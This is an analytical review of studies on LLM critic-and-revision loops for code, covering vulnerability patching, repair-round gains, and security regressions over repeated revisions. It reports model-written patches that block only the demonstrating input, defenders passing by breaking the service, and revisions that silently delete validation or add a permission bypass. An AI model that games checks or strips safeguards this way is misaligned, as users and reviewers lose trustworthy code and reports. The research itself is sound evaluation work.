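*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision loop in which the reviewer demonstrates a vulnerability by exploiting it. An attacking agent, the red team, probes an isolated copy of a web application for up to 30 turns. If it breaks in, it writes a report identifying the vulnerable file, the faulty code and the underlying cause. A defending agent, the blue team, uses the report to find and patch the fault, then restarts the application to check that the fault is gone and the service still works. If the repair fails, the defender gets at most three retries.

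The attacker then starts again on the patched application, so it can find faults that the patch introduced. The cycle repeats up to five times. It ends earlier if neither agent finds anything new, if the patching step fails to run, or if the number of vulnerabilities stays the same for three cycles.

A defender can stop an attack by breaking the application, for example by deleting the vulnerable page. The main measure therefore counts only repairs that leave the service running. For $N$ vulnerabilities, let $a_i$ be 1 if the attack on vulnerability $i$ succeeds, and let $r_i$ be 1 if the service passes its regression check:

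$$\text{true defence rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[a_i=0 \text{ and } r_i=1\right]$$

The *service disruption rate* is the share of cases in which the attack fails but so does the regression check.

The experiment covered ten vulnerabilities in one pharmacy management system, with the attacker and defender both running on Gemini 3 Flash. The true defence rate reached 80% in the third cycle and 90% in the fifth, with no service disruption. In a comparison system whose agents cooperated instead, disruption reached 60%. Huang, Liu and colleagues conclude from the logs that the attacker's precise reports kept the defender from making indiscriminate changes.

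That explanation is plausible, but 90% here means nine vulnerabilities in a single application. The rate also depends on the attacker's skill, since a failed attack counts in the defender's favour even if a better attacker would have succeeded. The regression check looks for signs such as server errors and missing interfaces, so it might well pass a page that loads normally but shows the wrong result.

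### Patches that stop only one attack

A loop that verifies a patch by rerunning the input that first demonstrated the fault can approve a patch that blocks that input but leaves the fault in place. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes two patches for a crash in PHP's `range()` function, which occurred when the function mistook other kinds of input for text. The maintainers corrected the faulty condition, while the alternative patch raised an error unless both arguments were text.

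Both patches stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests. But the alternative also rejected `range(9.9, '0')`, a legitimate call that should return a list of numbers. Only a new test that the maintainers added with their fix caught this.

Le and colleagues collected tests of this kind for 112 bugs in 84 projects. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that patches from the newest of the three Claude models the team compared stopped the crash in about 90% of cases but passed the maintainers' tests in only about 61%. Some of the gap may come from tests that require a fix to follow the maintainers' design, a fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

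*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on further crashing inputs made by fuzzing, then compared the program's behaviour on harmless inputs with its behaviour under a carefully audited reference patch. Meta's AutoPatchBench (2025) already included fuzzing and a similar comparison. On PatchBench's 213 tasks, the three best agents passed more than 97% when the only check was the original crashing input, 75% to 82% with the extra crashing inputs, and roughly half when the patched program also had to behave correctly.

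PatchBench probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary bugs, because it includes only those whose cause lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. But agents do seem to favor patching the code where the program crashed. In 92 of the tasks given to Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on an older benchmark, the developers had made their fix outside the listed functions. In 64% of these, Codex's patch changed a listed function and still stopped the crash.

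One such patch was for mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. The compiler was passing arguments in the wrong form, but the agent only added a check where the program crashed. The compiler still had the bug, so other functions could fail in the same way.

### How deployed systems check a patch

Google's CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs vulnerabilities, checks code using static analysis, fuzzing, comparison of program behaviour and solvers that reason about logical conditions (Popa and Flynn, 2025, *Introducing CodeMender*). In one case, the crash report showed a memory overflow, but CodeMender traced the cause to how the program tracked XML elements.

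After CodeMender writes a patch, a language-model critic compares the old and new code for regressions. Another model judges whether the program still does the same job, and the agent revises the patch if the judge finds a problem. When CodeMender was announced, researchers also reviewed every patch before submitting it to a project. CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source software in its first six months, but Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches the checks or the reviewers rejected.

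CodeMender became available as a managed service in July 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*). It builds the customer's code in a sandbox and tries to demonstrate each vulnerability before patching it, according to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*. Model judges then check that the patch preserves the program's behaviour, and a developer must approve the change.

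Google also connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, explain that the system tests in isolation whether each patch compiles, resolves the crash and passes the functional tests. The wrong PHP patch would have passed checks like these, so CodeMender's other checks or the Google engineers who review the patches during the beta phase would have to catch it.

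OpenAI introduced a similar agent, Aardvark, in October 2025 and renamed it Codex Security in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. A later pipeline worked on a much larger scale. In one run, it confirmed and wrote patches for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel that could let an ordinary user gain more control of a computer. The run cost $1.2 million, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, or about $1,270 per vulnerability (calculated). The count doesn't measure how many of the patches were correct.

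People still do much of the final checking. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme for open-source projects in which engineers from the security company Trail of Bits reviewed every reported issue before a maintainer saw it, because the models produced many false positives. The engineers reproduced the evidence, checked it against each project's documentation, removed duplicates and reassessed the severity.

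A study by the password company 1Password suggests that patches need the same scrutiny. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six complex vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026. The models had a single attempt in some runs, and in others they could revise their patches with help from a validator or explore freely. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality* reports that 54% of the patches failed to fix the vulnerability, added a new one, or both. Of the patches that fixed the vulnerability, more than a third were fragile and 20% changed how the application worked.

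These rates come from difficult conditions. The researchers chose vulnerabilities that needed complex fixes, and some prompts contained wrong information about the cause. The same two models also graded the patches, so the grades may contain errors. 1Password acknowledges in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* that its constraints may have limited the agents, and suggests testing next whether stronger verification changes the results.

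## How much better does the finished code get, and in how many rounds?

Ordinary programming tasks show the effect of each round more clearly than security patches do, because a test suite can score the program after every revision. Kiecker and colleagues tested four published repair tools, one of them in two versions, and a plain chat that passed errors back to the model. They ran each of these six set-ups with Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and the 2024 model GPT-4o mini. The tasks were writing code, writing tests and translating code between programming languages. Each set-up could make up to ten repairs after the first draft, and the team recorded the share of completed tasks after each repair.

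The table shows how much that share grew at each repair compared with the step before, averaged over the three models.

| Tool | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 | Repair 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| LDB | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in first prompt | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
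| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

These are relative increases, so a rise from 10% to 20% of tasks counts as 100%, and a rise from 80% to 84% counts as 5%. An increase of 871.4% means nearly ten times as many completed tasks. Since a model can't complete more than 100% of tasks, at least one must have started at about 10% or lower (calculated). This version of OpenCodeInterpreter left the tests out of the first prompt and used their results only as feedback, so the model probably had to guess details such as the function name. The version with the tests in the first prompt started much higher and had little room to improve. Most of the gain from the first repair therefore came from information that the first prompt could have included. Huang and colleagues had found the same flaw in one of the Self-Refine experiments.

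With every tool, most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs. Compounding the published averages puts 67% to 97% of the total gain within three repairs and 81% to 98% within four. These figures are rough, because averages over several models don't compound exactly. INTERVENOR was the slowest, with about a fifth of its gain coming after the fourth repair, but its later steps were small, and a gain of 0.7% on HumanEval is about one more problem solved.

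The study used low-cost models, and stronger ones may need fewer repairs. Kiecker and colleagues didn't repeat every run, so small differences between the late steps could be due to chance. The automated checks can also pass faulty code. Kiecker and colleagues conclude that a tool's design matters more than the model, because each tool's curve had a similar shape with all three models. This conclusion is less certain, because almost every tool ran on its own set of tasks, which may explain the shape of its curve.

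In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) found the same early gains with seven models from 2024 and 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Llama models. Up to four repairs raised their HumanEval scores by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points and their MBPP scores by 16.0 to 30.0. The first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of the improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest HumanEval gain, but part of it came from a low first score, because the model's reasoning text sometimes interfered with the software that extracted its code.

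The models repaired more errors when the feedback pointed to the problem. On HumanEval, they eventually fixed about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, which the error message identifies, and about 45% of programs that ran but gave a wrong answer. Llama 3.3 70B gained 12.2 points in two repairs when the prompt asked it to explain the error and its cause before giving the fix, compared with 6.7 points when the prompt asked only for corrected code. The first drafts in those two runs also differed by three points, so some of the gap may be noise.

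### Why later rounds repair less

A falling gain per round could simply mean that fewer faulty programs are left to repair. Adnan, Xu and Kuhn correct for this in *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) by dividing the number of problems solved at attempt $i$, written $S_i$, by the number still unsolved when that attempt began:

$$I_i=\frac{S_i}{N_i},\qquad N_i=N-\sum_{j=0}^{i-1}S_j$$

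The formula gives 34% for the first repair, 14% for the second, 12% for the third and 4% for the fourth when applied to Arimbur's published HumanEval counts, summed across all seven models. Another repair is evidently unlikely to fix a program that has already failed several times.

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, fitted a curve to figures of this kind for 18 models, most of them small or old. They let $E_0$ be the effectiveness at the start and $\lambda$ the rate of loss:

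$$E(t)=E_0e^{-\lambda t},\qquad t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

The second expression gives the number of attempts after which half the effectiveness is gone. This is 1.5 attempts for Qwen2.5-Coder ($\lambda = 0.46$) and 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B ($\lambda = 1.11$) (calculated). The curve fitted most of the models well, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem within about two attempts, which left too few points to fit.

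Adnan and Kuhn describe this as a loss of debugging capability, with most models losing 60% to 80% of it in two or three attempts. But the repair rate can fall in the same way even if a model's capability stays constant. Suppose, using invented rates, that half of the failed programs have a 60% chance of repair in every round and the other half have a 5% chance. The repair rate is then 32.5% in the first round, 21.3% in the second and 13.3% in the third, only because the easier programs tend to be repaired first.

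An experiment with fresh starts gives better evidence that models get stuck. Adnan and Kuhn kept the total at six attempts, but partway through they cleared the conversation and gave the model only the original problem. They used each model's curve to choose when to restart. All nine models in the published comparison did better than with continuous debugging when restarted at the point where the curve predicted that debugging would have lost 80% of its effectiveness. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.6% to 81.7% and Phi-4 from 93.3% to 96.3%. Restarting earlier, at the 50% point, helped seven of the nine and slightly hurt the other two.

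The difficulty of the remaining problems would not explain why a restart helped more than another repair, so the old conversation was probably making it harder for some models to fix their code. The size of the benefit from restarting is less certain, because the restart points came from curves fitted to the same benchmark, and for several models the difference was only one to five problems out of 164.

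### Revising compared with starting again

A loop with four repairs gives the generator five attempts, and five attempts would beat one even if the criticism had no effect. A fair test therefore compares revision with resampling at equal compute. Matching the number of attempts isn't quite enough, because revision also takes compute to process the old code and feedback in each prompt and to generate the criticism.

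Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, made this comparison with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama. The model wrote several programs, then explained why each one that failed the tests had failed and wrote a repaired version. The baseline was the same number of programs written from scratch and checked with the same tests. The team saw the same trends when they repeated the analysis counting tokens instead of programs.

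The gains from repair were often small, and sometimes there were none. On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises and contest problems, GPT-4 with ten drafts and one repair of each did 5% better in relative terms than with 20 fresh drafts. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it did 3% worse, also in relative terms, than with 22 fresh drafts. Writing several different drafts improves the chance that at least one is close to correct, while ten repairs of the same bad idea may all fail. It was also hard to predict when repair would do better, because problems that are easy to repair also tend to be easy to solve from scratch.

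Poor criticism was one limit on self-repair. When GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's failures, the repair loop beat both self-repair and resampling at every budget. Replacing GPT-4's own explanations with those of human programmers raised the share of successful repairs from 33.3% to 52.6%.

A search can also mix the two strategies. Tang et al. (2024), in *Code Repair with LLMs Gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, treat each faulty program as a slot machine with an unknown payout. Their algorithm, REx, chooses between revising the program that passes the most tests (*exploiting*) and revising one that has been revised less often (*exploring*). It chooses by *Thompson sampling*. For each program, it draws a random value from a range of plausible values for how promising that program is, then revises the program with the highest draw. A program with good test results usually gets the highest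 draw, but one that has been revised less often sometimes does, because its range is wider.

According to *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025), REx needed roughly a fifth to a half as many model calls as simpler search orders on hard problems. In one test, REx solved 73.7% of a set of problems that required finding loop invariants, which are conditions that stay true each time a program's loop repeats. It used up to 300 GPT-4 calls per problem. The published result for a specialised solver was 60.5%.

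On newer models, the results depend on the task. Arimbur compared up to four repairs with five independent samples on HumanEval:

| Model | Solved with repair | Tokens | Solved with five samples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

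Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens than sampling and suits stronger models. The percentages of problems solved give some support to the claim about stronger models, although the repairs used the model's most likely output each time and the samples were deliberately more random. The token saving is doubtful because the repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, while the sampling seems to have produced all five programs for every problem.

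For Qwen3, the published counts imply 225 model calls with repair and 820 with sampling. Repair therefore averaged about 450 tokens per call, and sampling about 270. If sampling had also stopped at the first success and needed 225 attempts, it would have used about 61,000 tokens, compared with 102,000 for repair.

*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that repeated independent attempts at competitive programming problems beat a coding agent across all the models and difficulty levels tested, whether the budget was measured in money or model calls. The agent often spent much of its budget on unproductive refinements. The study tested only one agent framework, SWE-agent, which was designed for repairing software projects, so an agent built for contests might have done better.

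In *WybeCoder* (2026), where models write programs together with proofs of correctness, the best split between more turns in one attempt and more separate attempts depended on the total budget, and possibly on how each model had been trained. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) automatically starts a new solution once further revision stops changing the old one. At equal compute, it matched a majority vote among independent answers on three of five mathematics benchmarks, and its longest chain of steps that had to run in sequence was up to 2.4 times shorter.

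Rewriting a short contest program takes little compute, so a revision loop is worthwhile only if it repairs the program very efficiently. Revision is easier to justify when the feedback contains information that a fresh attempt would lack, or when the artefact is too large to replace. These comparisons don't establish whether revision is better for large projects, where rewriting everything is rarely realistic.

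### How scoring can flatter a loop

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) scores sequential refinement in two ways. Without tests, the agent retries after reading its previous attempt, and its last attempt counts. With tests, it also learns whether each attempt passed, and any passing attempt can count.

Stopping when a program passes the grading tests can turn a harmful loop into a helpful one. As an illustration with invented rates, suppose 70% of first drafts are correct, and each round of revision fixes 20% of the incorrect programs and breaks 10% of the correct ones. If the loop revises every program and the last version counts, the share of correct programs falls to 69% after one round and 68% after two. If the loop stops when a program passes the tests, the share rises to 76% and then 81%. The generator and its revisions are no better, but the loop no longer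 revises correct programs. The answer key had the same effect in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

Keep-best has a similar effect, since the best version so far can never get worse. It is a sensible policy if the loop can identify the best version. But if researchers use hidden grading tests to choose that version, the score depends on information the loop doesn't have.

Arimbur's curves can't fall either, because a problem counts as solved from the first time a program passes the benchmark's tests. With Llama 3.1 8B, the score rises from 67.1% to 76.8% with repair, but five fresh samples checked with the same tests reached 79.9%, so the extra attempts could account for the whole gain. Olausson and colleagues also gave their loop the full set of tests, but their baseline had them too, so the comparison is fair. Both methods should still score lower for users who have no such tests.

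A comparison can also be too generous to resampling. *SELF-REDRAFT* (2025) describes a loop that writes up to 17 programs in 16 rounds without running any of them. The loop solved fewer problems than eight fresh samples did, but the eight samples got credit for a problem if any one of them was correct. Somebody would still have to find the correct one without running the code.

### Longer projects

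In a project that takes hours, an agent may stop with much of the work unfinished. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an outer loop sends the agent back to work. Its 112 tasks come from university courses, the histories of open-source projects, and research code that developed over several papers. Each task consists of smaller units with their own tests. Once a unit passes, its tests become regression tests for later work.

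With Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, the outer loop raised the number of completed tasks from 19 to 28, or from 17% to 25%. With GPT-5.5 in Codex, the number rose from 16 to 24. The completion rate rose in every combination of model and agent except one with an old Qwen model, which completed no tasks with or without the loop. However, the runs with the loop got extra work time, and Li and colleagues didn't compare them with fresh attempts at the same cost.

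They also compared four ways of keeping an agent at work. Claude's dynamic workflows, which divide the work among several agents, completed the most tasks (24.1%) and caused an average of 0.36 regressions per run. Claude Code's goal mode, which checks after each turn whether the agent has met its goal, completed 17.7% with 0.13 regressions per run. An agent that finishes more units has more to break, so a higher regression count doesn't necessarily mean more careless work. The agents also received no notice from the benchmark when a unit had started to fail again.

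Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopArena*, studied the model that manages the loop. A worker agent running on Qwen3.7-Plus did all the coding. After each stretch of work, a second agent summarised the progress, and a "controller" model read the summary and decided whether the worker should continue, check something or stop. The controller couldn't see the code or run it. The team ran each of 80 long tasks three times under every form of control:

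| Control | Tasks completed | Estimated cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | $2.61 |
| The original goal, repeated each time | 31.3% | $9.47 |
| GLM 5.2 | 24.2% | $11.97 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.3% | $32.66 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33.8% | $11.58 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 34.2% | $12.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8% | $20.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.3% | $34.68 |

GPT-5.5 was the best controller, but simply repeating the goal achieved about 43% of its improvement over no control (calculated). GLM 5.2 did worse than no control. Most of the extra money usually went on the additional coding that the controller requested, not on the controller's own calls. DeepSeek's calls as controller, for example, cost only $0.15 per run.

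Each additional task completed, relative to an uncontrolled worker, cost about $150 with Qwen3.7-Plus and $370 with GPT-5.5 (calculated from the published averages). These estimates price every repeated token in full, so actual costs may be lower. One run with GPT-5.5 in control cost as much as 13 uncontrolled runs. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether several cheap runs and a good verifier would complete more tasks for the same money.

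*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger loop, in which Claude translated about 535,000 lines of Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, from the Zig programming language to Rust. One agent wrote or repaired each piece, at least two reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers worked in fresh conversations and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled without an error but would have released memory while another library was still using it.

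Review alone didn't produce a working program. At first, the agents weren't allowed to run the compiler because dozens of them were sharing one machine. They translated and reviewed all 1,448 files this way, and the compiler later reported about 16,000 errors. The agents then worked through compiler errors, crashes and failed tests in loops, still with two reviewers for each set of changes. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. The complete suite passed on all six platforms 11 days after the project began, at a cost of about $165,000.

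Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. There was also no port done without reviewers for comparison. The project had two unusual advantages: the old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and the existing tests didn't depend on the program's language.

Users and developers have since found 19 regressions, all now fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, one line updated a list of files inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, so the update was removed too. The reviewers had approved that line, and the code had passed a test suite with more than a million checks.

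## Can repeated revision make code less secure?

The regressions in Bun changed the program's behavior, so its users could notice them. But a revision that deletes the code for rejecting malicious input may have no effect that ordinary users or tests would detect. A revision causes a *security regression* when a security check that passed before the revision fails after it.

Three studies have tracked the security of programs over repeated revisions, and each found that some became less secure. Their main figures range from 3.3% to 43.7%, partly because they measured different things.

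### Ten rounds of requests with no critic

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten secure programs in C and Java. They had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, revise each program for ten rounds under four kinds of prompt, which asked for more efficiency, new features, better security or general improvement. After five rounds, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. A percentage rise needs a starting count above zero, so the baseline for this figure must have included some vulnerabilities.

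The total counts are easier to interpret. Feature requests led to 158 vulnerabilities, about four times as many as the 38 from security prompts. New features need new code, which can contain new faults even if every old safeguard remains in place. More surprisingly, GPT-4o also introduced vulnerabilities when prompted to make a secure program more secure.

This experiment lacked most parts of a critic and revision loop. Three of the four kinds of prompt didn't ask for a repair, and no critic pointed out faults. No verifier could reject a harmful change, so each version became the starting point for the next. The results are therefore weak evidence about loops with a security reviewer, such as MACGen. The experiment also used only ten programs, which had little room to become more secure.

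Another team repeated the four kinds of request on more programs and tried to prevent the damage. Agyekum and Santos (2026) later adapted the original design to a real repair loop in *Does Fixing Break Security?*

### Chains that ended with more vulnerabilities

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) used 24 Python and Java programs averaging 124 lines. The programs did security-sensitive jobs, such as logging users in, querying a database or opening files, and each came with working defences and a set of tests. Each pairing of a program with a kind of request formed a *chain* of ten rounds, which gave 96 chains per model.

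With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the chains ended with more vulnerabilities than they began with. The rate was again highest for feature requests (52.8%) and lowest for requests to improve security (28.6%). It was 44.5% for vague requests and 38.2% for requests to improve speed. However, these four rates average 41.0%, not 43.7%, and none of them matches a whole number of chains out of 24 (calculated), so at least some of them must come from a different set of chains.

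The static analysis tool Semgrep counted the vulnerabilities, but it often misclassifies individual programs. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared Semgrep's results with human judgements of 1,080 code samples written by language models. Semgrep classified 60% of the samples as secure and the humans 61%, but they agreed on only 65% of individual samples. The totals were close because Semgrep's false alarms and missed faults nearly cancelled out, which needn't happen when a study measures whether each program got better or worse.

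Chen and colleagues then ran three other models and counted only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. The share of chains that got worse was 10.5% with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. These rates are much lower than GPT-4o's 43.7%, but the narrower count could explain the difference even if the newer runs were no more secure.

A share of this kind also leaves out the chains that improved. The average number of serious vulnerabilities per chain rose by 0.13 with GPT-5-Nano, but fell by 0.01 with Claude and 0.13 with DeepSeek. With Claude and DeepSeek, revision made some programs less secure but did not raise this average.

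### Why static analysis misses a deleted safeguard

One remedy is to run static analysis after every revision and reject any version with new findings. Chen and colleagues compared this *gate* with several other protections, using GPT-5-Nano. The table shows the share of chains that ended with more serious Semgrep findings, the share that ended with more hidden problems, and the total lines added or deleted.

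| Protection | More Semgrep findings | More hidden problems | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% | 54,263 |
| Self-Refine | 11.5% | 10.4% | 91,086 |
| Static-analysis gate | 0.0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Test gate | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Test and static-analysis gates | 0.0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0.0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

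The zeros in the first column follow from the design, because the gate rejected every version in which Semgrep reported a new vulnerability, and Semgrep also produced the final count. The second column measures what Chen and colleagues call latent security degradation, or *hidden degradation*, in which a program loses a safeguard without triggering any rule.

Deleting a safeguard may leave no dangerous pattern for static analysis to find. In one case, the model deleted a function called `validate_user_input` when asked to simplify a program. The program still kept user input separate from its database commands, a standard defence against injected commands, so neither Semgrep nor a second tool, CodeQL, flagged the change. The change may not have been exploitable, but it removed a layer of protection.

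The other published examples are an empty error handler, which silently discarded information about failures, and a way around a permission check, which the model added when a user asked for an administrator shortcut. No rule covered the bypass, although it could do more harm than a missing duplicate check.

These examples explain why hidden degradation gets through a static-analysis gate, but not why the gate would raise it from 12.5% to 20.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may treat a clean scan as proof of safety and attempt larger changes. Their figures give this little support, because the model changed slightly fewer lines with the gate than without it, and hidden degradation was even more common with the test gate, which used no scan.

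The two percentages correspond to 12 and 20 chains out of 96. If the chains were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time (calculated). There is therefore much better evidence that the gate failed to prevent hidden degradation than that it caused more of it.

Static analysis can miss most ordinary vulnerabilities too. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep and another tool, Bandit, on programs that worked but failed at least one security test. On SecEvalPlus, one of their three benchmarks, the tools flagged 4.2% to 5.6% of these programs, depending on the model that wrote them. A loop that fixed everything the tools reported would still have left more than 94% of these insecure programs unchanged.

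### Synthesis from counterexamples

SCAFFOLD-CEGIS takes its structure and part of its name from *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS), an older method of building programs automatically from a formal specification. Let $\varphi(P,x)$ mean that program $P$ behaves correctly on input $x$. The aim is a program that is correct on every permitted input, but there are usually far too many inputs to consider at once. The method therefore keeps a small set $X$ of inputs and alternates between two searches:

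$$\text{find } P \text{ such that } \varphi(P,x) \text{ for all } x\in X$$

$$\text{find } x^{*} \text{ such that } \neg\varphi(P,x^{*})$$

A synthesiser does the first search and a formal verifier does the second. If the verifier finds an input $x^{*}$ on which the program fails, this *counterexample* is added to $X$ and the synthesiser searches again. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the program is finished.

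Suppose the program should return the larger of two numbers. The synthesiser first proposes returning the first number, and the verifier finds a counterexample, the pair (1, 2). The synthesiser then proposes returning the second number, which is right for that pair but wrong for the verifier's next counterexample, (2, 1). The next proposal compares the numbers and returns the larger one, and the verifier finds no counterexample. Every new proposal has to be right on all the earlier counterexamples, so the search can't repeat a mistake it has already ruled out.

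Chen and colleagues keep this cycle but have no formal specification of security, so they replace the verifier with tests, static analysis and a check that particular safeguards are still present. As a counterexample, the generator receives a written report of what failed, where, and which constraint the code broke. A language model can misread or ignore such a report, so it may still repeat the mistake.

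### Four gates, retries and rollback

Before each revision, an agent searches the program for code that protects it and records what it finds as *anchors*. It looks for functions with names such as `validate` or `sanitize`, and it matches known defensive patterns, such as an error that the program raises when a user lacks permission. It also traces the path from user input to risky operations, such as running a database command, which can reveal a protective function with an unusual name. The generator receives the anchors and the request, and writes a new version. That version has to pass four gates:

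1. *Correctness*: the program passes all its tests.
2. *Static analysis*: the number of critical and high-severity findings doesn't rise, and neither does the overall risk score relative to the length of the program.
3. *Size of the change*: the numbers of added and deleted lines stay within fixed limits.
4. *Anchors*: the important safeguards are still in place. The generator can ask to move a safeguard to another part of the code if the new version offers the same protection.

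After most failures, the generator receives a report and tries again. If it runs out of retries, or if the new version lacks a critical anchor, the system restores the last accepted version and moves on to the next request. Another agent turns repeated failures into general advice for later rounds, such as not deleting functions whose names contain "validate".

Let $V(P_i)$ be the number of vulnerabilities that static analysis reports in version $i$. With no tolerance for new ones, the gates guarantee that

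$$V(P_{i+1})\le V(P_i)$$

in every round. This is a guarantee about the tool's count, and a program can become less secure while the count stays the same. The anchors are meant to cover that gap.

Hidden degradation fell to 2.1%, or 2 chains out of 96, compared with 12 chains without protection. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference (p is about 0.005 by the same rough test as before). However, the system rejected 38.9% of the revisions and completed only 77.1% of the requested changes. This caution may explain some of the benefit, since a rejected change can't remove a safeguard, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. The combined test and static-analysis gates allowed about a third fewer changed lines than SCAFFOLD-CEGIS and still had 12.5% hidden degradation.

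Chen and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. Without the advice from past failures, the generator fixed 23.2% of rejected revisions, down from 52.7%. They didn't publish hidden degradation for these reduced versions, so their results don't show how much the anchors contributed to the fall in hidden degradation to 2.1%.

Rollback and retry also helped in a study of ordinary faults. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, gave six older models 542 short programming tasks and followed each with seven further requests, such as adding caching or validating the input. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, the code lost behaviour that had been correct earlier in the conversation. Ma and colleagues then added a gate that reran the earlier tests and allowed one retry from the last version that had passed.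 The share of programs correct at the end rose from 75.8% to 87.9% with DeepSeek-V3 and from 31.6% to 47.3% with Llama 3.1 8B. Of the remedies they tried, only this one helped all six models.

### How the hidden degradation was judged

The 2.1% depends on the judgement of another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, which reviewed the first and last versions of each program and listed security problems, such as missing defences, with their line numbers. A chain counted as degraded if the list for the last version was longer. The reviewer played no part in the gates, so the generator had no feedback from which to learn to satisfy it.

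Chen and colleagues confirmed only the three published examples by hand. They argue that comparing two reviews of the same program partly cancels out the reviewer's biases. This works for a consistent bias, such as always complaining about a certain library, but not for random mistakes. One extra false alarm in the second review makes an unchanged program look less secure. The measure also counts a trivial complaint the same as a missing permission check.

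The reviewer's counts of reliability problems, such as unfinished functions, are another reason for caution. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, these problems increased in 62.5% of the Java chains and 58.1% of the Python chains, but the published overall rate is 52.5%. An overall rate can't be lower than the rates for both of its parts, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or cover different chains.

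Human judgement is not an easy substitute. Lunghi and colleagues had two experienced engineers label 50 programs as secure or insecure, and the engineers agreed on only 33. The same engineer was stricter in 15 of the 17 disagreements. A GPT-5.1 judge matched the engineers on 28 of the 33 programs where they agreed (calculated from the published 84.9%). A model can therefore reasonably judge large differences, such as 12 chains versus 2, but a difference of a few chains may be due to the judge rather than the code.

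### Repairing infrastructure code

The study by Agyekum and Santos is closer to the loops in earlier sections, because the generator had to repair faults that were reported to it. The study used *infrastructure code*, files that describe the servers, storage and networks a company wants from a cloud provider. The program Terraform reads these files and sets up what they describe. Another program, Checkov, examines the files for insecure settings, such as storage without encryption, and marks each check as passed or failed for each part of the system.

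Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, both available by December 2024, wrote code for 458 scenarios under several kinds of prompt. They then had up to five rounds to repair it using error reports from Terraform and Checkov. Agyekum and Santos call the sequence of versions from one run a *timeline*. They analysed 5,968 timelines, which contained 4,440 pairs of successive versions where both versions had Checkov results, and tracked 30 separate checks.

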